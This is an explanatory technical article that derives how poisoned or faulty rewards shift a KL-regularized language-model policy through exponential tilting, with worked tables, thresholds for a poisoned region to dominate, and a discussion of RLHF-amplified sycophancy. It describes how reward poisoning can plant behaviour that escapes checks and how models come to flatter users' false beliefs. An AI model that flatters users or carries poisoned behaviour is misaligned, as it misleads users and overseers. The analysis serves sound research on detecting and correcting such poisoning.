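# How Poisoned Rewards Shift a KL-Regularized Policy: Exponential Tilting of the Reference Model

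## The KL-regularized objective and its closed-form solution

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to shape a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes answers, a scorer gives each answer a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward poisoning occurs when some of those scores are wrong, either because an attacker tampered with them or because the scorer is faulty. Developers commonly add a penalty to the training objective that discourages the model from drifting away from its starting version, and this penalty partly determines how far wrong scores can move the model. With the penalty, the ideal end point of training has an exact formula, exponential tilting, from which the effect of a wrong score can be derived with fairly short algebra.

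### Policies, rewards and the penalty

A language model receives a *prompt* $x$ and writes an *output* $y$ one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns every possible output a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, $\pi$ is called a *policy*, so "the policy" and "the model" mean the same thing here.

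The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the score of an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a *reward model*, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of outputs. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as a program that marks an answer right or wrong. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reward training, which developers have often already fine-tuned on example answers.

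The usual reason not to maximize reward alone, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the policy may exploit errors in a learned reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give another reason, which holds even for a perfect reward. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best output, or on the few outputs that tie for best. Such a policy is no longer a useful model of language, and the paper cites loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation as the observed symptoms.

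The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means an average over outputs sampled from the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the new model's probabilities and the reference model's, taken over the new model's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The objective subtracts $\beta$ units of reward for each unit of KL, where $\beta > 0$ is the KL coefficient. Token-level training code usually gives the reward at the end of the output and spreads the penalty over the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. The log-ratios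 of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole output, so the total penalty is the same.

### Deriving the optimum

The derivation needs no calculus. Fix a prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and write down a candidate policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. The normalizing constant $Z$ is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

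$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Now substitute this expression for $r$ in the objective. The terms in $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same distribution. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and the best achievable value is $\beta\log Z$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result from the nonnegativity of KL alone, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the identity for every policy $\pi$.

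The identity also shows that any policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimal objective value by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a policy two units of KL away from $\pi^*$ loses only 0.1 units of the objective. When $\beta$ is small, a training run can therefore stop a fair distance from $\pi^*$ and still have a nearly optimal objective value.

### When the formula holds

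$Z$ has to be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is when the set of outputs is finite or, more generally, when the reward has an upper bound. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a cap on output length has finitely many outputs, so $Z$ can be infinite only in idealized settings where the reward has no upper bound.

Tilting also cannot give an output $y$ positive probability if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0$. The product is zero whatever the reward, and any policy that gave $y$ positive probability would incur an infinite KL penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the rule in this form. The rule seldom applies exactly to language models, because they compute next-token probabilities with a function that never returns an exact zero. But training on sampled outputs will in practice never include an output whose reference probability is $10^{-30}$, so it provides no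 direct reward signal about that output, even if the formula gives the output a large share of the optimal policy's probability.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A neural network uses one set of weights for all prompts and may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. Training algorithms are also approximate. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common training algorithm) as one approximate optimizer of this objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a chosen threshold. The formula gives the objective's optimum, and a trained model may or may not be close to it.

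### Three outputs at two values of β

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. A is the ordinary good answer, B is a poor one, and C is a rare one with the highest reward.

| Output | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.70 | 0.839 | 0.559 |
| B | 0 | 0.29 | 0.128 | 0.004 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.436 |

At $\beta = 1$ the three multipliers are $e^1 = 2.72$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^2 = 7.39$. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.903, 0.290 and 0.074. These sum to $Z = 2.267$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the fourth column. The probability of output C more than triples, but C remains rare. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.25 raises each multiplier to the fourth power, giving $e^4 = 54.6$, $1$ and $e^8 = 2981$. Now $Z = 68.3$, and the probability of C rises from 1% under the reference model to more than 40%.

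Output A gains probability at $\beta = 1$ but loses it at $\beta = 0.25$, although its reward has not changed and is still above the reference policy's average of 0.72. An output gains probability only if its multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ exceeds $Z$, that is, if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$. This threshold is 0.82 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.06 at $\beta = 0.25$, so A's reward of 1 is above the first value and slightly below the second. Because all outputs share the same $Z$, a large enough reward on C lowers the probability of other outputs, even ones with good rewards.

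In the same example, weakening the penalty raises expected reward but moves the policy further from the reference. Expected reward is 0.72 under the reference policy, 0.90 at $\beta = 1$, and 1.43 at $\beta = 0.25$, while the divergence from the reference policy is 0, 0.09, and 1.50, respectively.

### Reward scale and added constants

The reward enters the formula only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. A KL coefficient of 0.1 therefore means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a paper on human and animal planning that uses the same objective, describes its coefficient as scaling control costs in units of reward. It also shows that the problem becomes pure reward maximization as the coefficient goes to zero, and that the policy stays at its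 default as the coefficient goes to infinity, because only the penalty matters.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies every numerator by $e^{c/\beta}$ and multiplies $Z$ by the same factor, so nothing changes. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities makes this plain, because $Z$ drops out of it:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\;e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}.$$

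Only differences in reward between outputs to the same prompt affect the optimal policy. A poisoned scorer that rates every output too high by the same amount therefore does not change the optimum. Its errors change the optimum only to the extent that they differ between outputs to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model, also relies on reward differences, because any term shared by both outputs cancels.

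### The same tilt, token by token

Language models choose tokens rather than whole outputs, so the formula needs a next-token version. Let $h$ be the text so far, that is, the prompt and the tokens already written. Summing $\pi^*$ over all outputs that begin with $h$ gives the probability that the ideal policy reaches $h$ at all, which is proportional to the reference policy's probability of reaching $h$ times its average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the ways of continuing from there. Define the *soft value* of $h$ as

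$$V(h) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,h\right].$$

Dividing the probability of reaching $h$ followed by token $a$ by the probability of reaching $h$ then gives the next-token rule:

$$\pi^*(a\mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\;e^{(V(ha)-V(h))/\beta}.$$

So the tilt at each step has the same form as before, with the soft value of the continuation in place of the reward. $V$ equals $\beta\log Z$ at the start of the output and the reward at the end. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states that the log-ratios of the tokens along any output sum to $r/\beta - \log Z$. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give the soft-value formula for language models and point out that it requires the next state to be certain once the model has picked a token. Plain text generation meets this condition, but an agent whose tools return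 unpredictable results does not, because the policy can tilt its own tokens but not the tool's reply.

A soft value lies between the average reward of the continuations and the best reward among them, and it moves towards the best as $\beta$ shrinks. It can be well above the average. In the three-output example, suppose B and C begin with the same token and A with a different one. Under the reference policy the shared token has probability 0.30 and is followed by C only one time in thirty, so the average reward after it is 0.07. Its soft value at $\beta = 0.25$ is 1.15, higher than A's, so the ideal policy raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.44. Tilting by the average reward would instead lower it to about 0.01, leaving C with almost no probability.

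Some published methods make this mistake. Zhou and colleagues criticize two earlier algorithms, CD and VAS, for guiding the reference policy with its ordinary expected reward, and show simple problems where such guidance fails to maximize reward or strays too far from the reference. Zhang describes a related problem with a common token-level update, which tilts each token's probability by its *advantage*, meaning how much better than average the current policy does after choosing that token. The product of these updates matches the whole-output optimum only when the accumulated local normalizing constants are the same for every output. Replacing advantages with optimal soft values removes the discrepancy.

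Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, consider the case where the reward is the reference model's own log-probability of the output. The optimal policy is then the reference distribution raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and renormalized. Raising each next-token distribution to that power separately gives a different policy, and the size of the difference depends on how spread out each token's continuations are. Any method that tilts whole outputs exactly therefore needs information about how the text might continue. In principle, a reward error on complete outputs also changes the probabilities of the first token, wherever early tokens differ in how often they lead to the outputs with the error.

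### The formula's history and its Bayesian reading

F. Esscher used this exponential tilt for insurance risk in 1932, and statisticians call it the Esscher transform. Cramér's 1938 article, translated into English as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (Cramér, 2018), applied it to the probability that a sum of many independent quantities, such as insurance claims, is far from its average. Cramér weighted the distribution of a single quantity $y$ by $e^{hy}$ and divided by the total weight, which he required to be finite. With $y$ as the reward and $h$ as $1/\beta$, this is the formula above, including its condition on $Z$.

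Control theorists reached the same expression through optimization. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) penalize a controller by the KL divergence between the path distributions of the controlled and uncontrolled systems. The optimal path distribution is the uncontrolled one multiplied by the exponential of minus the cost and divided by the normalizing constant $Z$. Its total cost, including the KL penalty, is $-\log Z$. They credit Todorov (2007) with this class of problems and build on Kappen's 2005 work. Ziebart and co-authors (2008) supplied the step-by-step equations for the soft value, and Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (2010) is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform. According to Dymetman, the people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results.

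Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, which is the most useful interpretation for thinking about corrupted rewards. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then renormalizes. Exponential tilting does the same, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimum is exactly the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A large $\beta$ makes the evidence weak and the update small. Training a network towards $\pi^*$ corresponds to variational inference, the standard technique of approximating a posterior distribution with a simpler one that is feasible to compute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof of the equivalence.

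On this reading, a poisoned reward is false evidence, and the model updates on it as on any other evidence. A prior that gives the affected outputs little probability offers some protection, but a strong enough likelihood overwhelms it. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between choosing a target distribution that does not match what people want and failing to get close to the target. Poisoning is a failure of the first kind, so better optimization makes it worse by bringing the policy closer to the wrong target. They acknowledge that the Bayesian account leaves some experimental patterns unexplained. For example, Bai and co-authors (2022) found that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, which the theory as Korbak and colleagues presented it does not predict.

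### Defining a poisoned region

Take a prompt and let $S$ be the set of outputs whose reward someone or something has corrupted. This is the *poisoned region*. In the simplest case the corruption adds a fixed amount $\Delta$, the *error size*, to the reward of every output in $S$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y)+\Delta & \text{if } y\in S,\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

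If $S$ contains every output, the error is a constant and has no effect. Otherwise, three more quantities describe the situation before the error arrives. The *prior mass* $q$ is the total probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to $S$. The *clean mass* $p$ is the total probability that the optimum for the uncorrupted reward gives to $S$. The *reward gap* $g$ is how much better the uncorrupted reward rates outputs outside $S$ than outputs inside it. When the reward takes one value inside $S$ and another outside, $g$ is just the difference. When rewards vary within each group, the exact version compares soft values:

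$$g = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\,\middle|\,y\notin S\right] - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\,\middle|\,y\in S\right].$$

Summing the tilted probabilities inside and outside $S$ and dividing one total by the other ties the three together:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\;e^{-g/\beta}.$$

Let $S$ contain only the poor answer B from the table, so $q = 0.29$. At $\beta = 1$ the gap is 1.02 and $p = 0.128$; at $\beta = 0.25$ the gap is 1.14 and $p = 0.004$. The gap changes slightly with $\beta$ because the outputs outside $S$ have different rewards, and a smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to the better of them, C. A region is *amplified* if it ends training with more probability than $q$, and *diluted* if it ends with less. The uncorrupted reward dilutes B at both values of $\beta$, and much more at $\beta = 0.25$.

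## One fixed error on one set of outputs

Suppose a scorer overrates every output in $S$ by the same amount $\Delta$ and scores everything else correctly. Training on the corrupted reward has its own ideal end point, which we can call $\tilde\pi$. On $S$, the exponential $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ is $e^{r/\beta}$ times an extra factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, and elsewhere the two are equal. So the poisoned optimum is the clean optimum $\pi^*$ tilted a second time:

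$$\tilde\pi(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}\times\begin{cases} e^{\Delta/\beta} & \text{if } y\in S,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs outside $S$ contribute $1-p$ to it, and outputs inside contribute $p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Adding up the probabilities inside $S$ gives the poisoned mass $\tilde p$, which is simpler still when written as odds:

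$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The error multiplies the odds of $S$ by exactly $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, regardless of the reference model, the true reward or the size of $S$. An error of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies them by about 22,000. If the scorer underrates $S$, $\Delta$ is negative and the odds shrink. Underrating $S$ has the same effect as overrating every other output by the same amount, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy.

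A positive error can multiply an output's probability under the clean optimum by at most the smaller of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ and $1/p$, because the denominator is at least 1 and at least $p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The bound $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ matters when $S$ is rare under the clean optimum, and $1/p$ matters when $S$ is common. For example, if the clean optimum gives $S$ a probability of 0.4, no positive error can multiply that probability by more than 2.5.

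The poisoned reward raises the probability of every output in $S$ by one factor and lowers the probability of every output outside $S$ by another, so relative probabilities within each group don't change. Suppose $S$ contains ten versions of an insecure program. If the clean optimum $\pi^*$ writes the third version twice as often as the first, the poisoned optimum $\tilde\pi$ does too. The poison changes only how often outputs from $S$ appear. A tester who samples from $\tilde\pi$ and discards the outputs in $S$ will therefore see exactly the distribution that $\pi^*$ produces outside $S$.

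### Starting from the reference model

The clean mass $p$ depends on $\beta$ too, so the formula in $p$ conceals part of what a change in $\beta$ does. Substituting the earlier relation between $p$, $q$ and the reward gap $g$, and taking logarithms, gives

$$\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{\Delta-g}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of $S$ after poisoned training. The first term on the right is the log-odds under the reference policy, and the second is the net reward advantage of $S$ divided by $\beta$. Poisoned training makes $S$ more likely than it was under the reference policy exactly when the error $\Delta$ exceeds $g$, the amount by which the true reward favours the alternatives.

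Suppose first that the true reward has one value inside $S$ and another outside, so that $g$ is a fixed number. The sign of $\Delta - g$ then determines the direction of the change, and $\beta$ controls its size. Lowering $\beta$ amplifies $S$ further if $\Delta$ exceeds $g$ and dilutes it further if $\Delta$ falls short of $g$. A small KL coefficient therefore does not always make poisoning worse, because it makes the policy follow the corrupted reward more closely, and that reward may still be lower on $S$ than outside it.

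The table gives the final probability of $S$ for an error of $\Delta = 2$.

| Prior mass q | Reward gap g | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.73% | 5.2% | 95.7% | above 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 7 × 10⁻⁷% | 5 × 10⁻⁶% | 0.002% | 32.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.27% | 0.73% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.061% | 0.037% | 0.008% | 0.0007% |

With no reward gap, a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a thousand outputs ($q = 0.001$) stays below 1% at $\beta = 1$ but appears in most outputs at $\beta = 0.2$. A behaviour that starts at one in a billion is still negligible at $\beta = 0.2$ but has almost a third of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$.

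When the gap is 2.5, $S$ becomes less probable at every $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.2$ its probability falls from one in a thousand under the reference policy to about one in 12,000, but without the error it would have fallen to about one in 270 million. A developer who compares the trained model with the starting one would see an unwanted behaviour becoming much rarer and might well conclude that the reward was sound. "Amplified" and "diluted" describe the change in $S$ from the reference policy. The damage done by the error is the difference from the clean optimum, and any positive error makes $S$ more probable than it would be there.

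### The error needed for half the probability

$S$ has half the probability when its log-odds are zero. Solving for the error gives

$$\Delta_{1/2} = g + \beta\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The error has to offset the lower true reward on $S$, which takes $g$, and the lower probability of $S$ under the reference policy, which takes $\beta\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. The second term grows only logarithmically as $S$ gets rarer. Making a rare region ten times rarer raises the threshold by about $2.3\beta$, which is 2.3 units of reward at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$. With $g = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand region and 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion region. At $\beta = 0.1$, the thresholds are 0.69 and 2.07. The one-in-a-billion region gets so close to half because 2.07 is only just above the error of 2 in the table.

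The affected outputs also go from rare to dominant abruptly when $\beta$ is small. Going from 10% to 90% of the probability raises their log-odds by 4.4, which takes an extra $4.4\beta$ of error, or 0.44 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. An error just short of the threshold, whether deliberate or accidental, has little effect, but a modest increase in it changes most of the model's answers.

All these numbers describe the optimum of the objective, which a real training run may never reach when $q$ is tiny. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that in ordinary policy-gradient training, wrong rewards on outputs that are improbable at the start barely affect the result.

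### When rewards differ within each group

Real rewards vary from output to output. The log-odds formula remains exact with the soft-value definition of $g$ from the previous section, but $g$ now changes with $\beta$. For large $\beta$, it approaches the average reward outside $S$ minus the average reward inside, both under the reference policy. For small $\beta$, it approaches the best reward outside $S$ minus the best reward inside, counting only outputs to which the reference policy gives nonzero probability. These two limits can be very different and can even have opposite signs.

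In the three-output example from the previous section, the outputs A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Suppose the scorer overrates the poor answer B by 1.5.

| β | Reward gap g for B | Probability of B after poisoning | Average true reward, clean optimum | Average true reward, poisoned optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 39.7% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
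| 0.25 | 1.14 | 63.2% | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 16.3% | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 1.79 | 0.13% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 makes the poison much more effective, but lowering it further almost removes the poison's effect. At moderate $\beta$, B's main competitor is the common answer A, whose reward of 1 is below B's corrupted reward of 1.5. At small $\beta$, the main competitor is the rare answer C, whose reward of 2 is higher than both. The gap rises from 1.01 in the large-$\beta$ limit to 2 in the small-$\beta$ limit, so it exceeds the error of 1.5 once $\beta$ is small enough.

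To find where the turn comes, we need the rate at which the mass of $S$ changes with $\beta$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for this. As $1/\beta$ increases, the average of any quantity under the tilted policy changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the reward under the same policy. Apply the rule to the quantity that is 1 on $S$ and 0 elsewhere, with the corrupted reward in place of the true one. The mass of $S$ then rises as $\beta$ falls if and only if $\Delta > d$, where

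$$d = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r\mid y\notin S] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r\mid y\in S]$$

is the difference in average true reward between the two groups under the clean optimum. (Poisoning leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone, so the clean optimum gives the right averages.) In the example, $d$ reaches 1.5 at $\beta \approx 0.235$, where B peaks at 63.4%. So when rewards vary there are two conditions to check. The comparison of $\Delta$ with $g$ determines whether $S$ ends up above its prior mass, and the comparison of $\Delta$ with $d$ determines whether a slightly smaller $\beta$ would raise it or lower it. When rewards are constant on each side, $g$ and $d$ are the same number and the two conditions merge.

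Shapira and colleagues construct a similar reversal. In their example, every output in one group has reward 1, while in the other group most outputs have reward 0 and a small fraction $\eta$ have a larger reward $R$. If $\eta R < 1$, the first group has the higher average reward and gains probability under weak optimization. Under strong optimization it loses probability, because the rare outputs with reward $R$ dominate the exponential average.

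The reverse can also happen, and it is more worrying for safety. Suppose every output outside $S$ has a true reward of 1, while inside $S$ 1% have a reward of 2 and the rest 0. At $\beta = 1$ the gap is 0.94, so $S$ loses probability even with an error of 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is $-0.54$, so $S$ would gain probability even without the error. Testing a reward model at one KL coefficient can therefore give the wrong answer about its effect at another.

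### Sycophancy as a test of the condition

Shapira and colleagues developed their rule to explain sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Here $S$ is the set of answers that agree, and the error comes from human raters who reward agreement more than accuracy. The reward model has already learned this bias, so we can measure $\Delta - g$ but not $\Delta$ or $g$ separately. As $\beta$ grows, this difference approaches the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers, both sampled from the reference policy.

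The researchers estimated this difference on factual questions with a user's mistaken opinion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" attached. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the rate of agreement rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on prompts where correction scored higher.

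The experiment is decent evidence that the sign of the reward difference predicts the direction of the shift, but it doesn't test the log-odds formula itself. Best-of-N selection favours high-scoring answers differently from KL-regularized training, and the experiment checked the direction of the change in the rate but didn't compare its size with a prediction. The instructions that made the model agree or disagree may also have produced answers unlike those it would give without them. A checkpoint trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model before it, but the paper reports only its overall rate, so it doesn't show that training separated the two kinds of prompt.

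Their exact expression for the shift, in the notation used here, is

$$\tilde p - q = q(1-q)\,\frac{m_{S} - m_{\text{rest}}}{\tilde Z},$$

where $m_S$ and $m_{\text{rest}}$ are the reference averages of $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ inside and outside $S$, and $\tilde Z$ is the normalizing constant for the corrupted reward. They point out that $q(1-q)$ is close to zero when the base policy is confident, and conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. That holds for modest values of $\Delta/\beta$ but not in general. In the first row of the first table, $q(1-q)$ is about 0.001, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the fraction beside it is about 957, so the shift is 0.956. A confident reference policy raises the threshold, by the logarithmic amount given above, and an error beyond that threshold still gets through.

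The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops amplification. Among all policies that give $S$ no more than its prior mass, the one closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum is the optimum for a reward with a fixed penalty on $S$. For a poisoned region with $\Delta > g$, that penalty is $\Delta - g$, which returns the mass of $S$ to exactly $q$. Returning it to $p$ would require a penalty of the full error $\Delta$. With $q = 0.001$, $g = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the correction leaves $S$ with a probability of one in a thousand, compared with about one in 150,000 under the clean optimum. The penalty also requires a detector that recognizes outputs in $S$ during training. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector of agreement to be noisy, so optimizing against it risks exploiting its mistakes.

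### How much true reward is lost

The unchanged probabilities within each group make the loss easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the average true reward inside $S$ under the clean optimum and $b$ the average outside, so that $d = b - a$. The clean optimum has expected true reward $pa + (1-p)b$. Poisoning leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged and replaces $p$ with $\tilde p$. Subtracting,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r] = (\tilde p - p)\,d.$$

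The loss exactly equals the extra probability of $S$ times $d$, the difference in average true reward. When B is overrated by 1.5 at $\beta = 0.25$, its probability rises by 0.628 and $d$ is 1.438, so the loss is 0.903. Average true reward drops from 1.43 to 0.53, below the 0.72 of the reference policy that training started from.

A given error does the most damage when the true reward is moderately lower on $S$ than elsewhere. Shifting probability into $S$ loses no true reward if $S$ is as good as everything else, and $S$ never gets much probability if it is far worse. With $\Delta = 2$, $\beta = 0.1$, $q = 0.001$ and constant rewards inside and outside $S$, the loss is greatest when the true reward is about 1.08 lower on $S$. $S$ then has about 91% of the probability, and the policy has lost 0.98 units of true reward.

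The case of zero cost deserves some care. In the first row of the first table, $g$ is 0, and at $\beta = 0.2$ the poison moves nearly all the probability into $S$ without changing expected true reward at all. If the true reward measures helpfulness and $S$ is the set of helpful answers that mention a certain company, a perfectly accurate second scorer would find nothing wrong. The KL divergence from the reference policy would show the change, because it rises from 0 to 6.4. The loss in the full objective, with the penalty included, follows from the identity in the previous section:

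$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi) = \beta\left[\tilde p\log\frac{\tilde p}{p} + (1-\tilde p)\log\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}\right].$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with probabilities $\tilde p$ and $p$ of landing in $S$. The general divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ reduces to this because the relative probabilities of outputs within $S$, and of outputs outside it, are the same under both policies. Here the loss is about 1.29, all of it from the penalty.

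The error can also raise average true reward. The KL penalty keeps the clean optimum below the highest available reward, so an error that favours good outputs pushes the policy towards them. If the scorer overrates C, the best of the three outputs, by 1 at $\beta = 1$, average true reward rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The objective still falls by 0.03, because the penalty increases by more than true reward does. A positive error on $S$ lowers average true reward only when $d$ is positive.

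### Comparing two outputs

The same algebra works for a pair of single outputs, and this pairwise form also has a use unrelated to poisoning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to explain why language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. They take the logarithm of the ratio formula from the previous section, so the log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities equals their log-ratio under the reference policy plus their reward difference divided by $\beta$.

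An error of $\Delta$ in the reward for one of the two outputs shifts this log-ratio by $\Delta/\beta$ in that output's favour. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used, the higher-scored output is $e^{100}$ (about $2.7\times10^{43}$) times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. This ratio is the same whether the 0.1 reflects a real difference in quality or a scoring mistake.

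Two outputs are equally likely when their log-ratio is zero, which happens when the rarer output's reward advantage equals $\beta$ times the difference between their reference log-probabilities. This is the pairwise counterpart of the half-mass threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition on a toy problem with two high-reward regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about $-4.05$, and the other had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of about $-5.95$. The condition predicts that the policy will switch to preferring the rarer, higher-reward region when $\beta$ falls below $0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$. The optimized policies switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

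In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same inequality to an accurate reward. They show that the optimal policy can still favour the worse of two outputs if the reference policy favours it strongly enough. They regard this as the correct trade-off for the objective rather than a failure of optimization.

The pairwise threshold is lower than the half-mass threshold. Suppose the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 equally good outputs. Any positive error on one of them makes it the most likely output. For it to make up half of all samples, the error must reach $6.9\beta$, because its probability must then equal that of the other 999 combined.

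When two outputs have equal rewards, the reward term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy, at every $\beta$. This is the pairwise form of the earlier result that relative probabilities inside $S$ do not change. Of the predictions, this one has the most mixed experimental results. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports experiments with small policies on 100 possible actions, where every action in two separate regions had the same reward. Policies trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, kept both regions at every positive KL coefficient tested. The comparison method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, has a different optimum and collapsed to one region.

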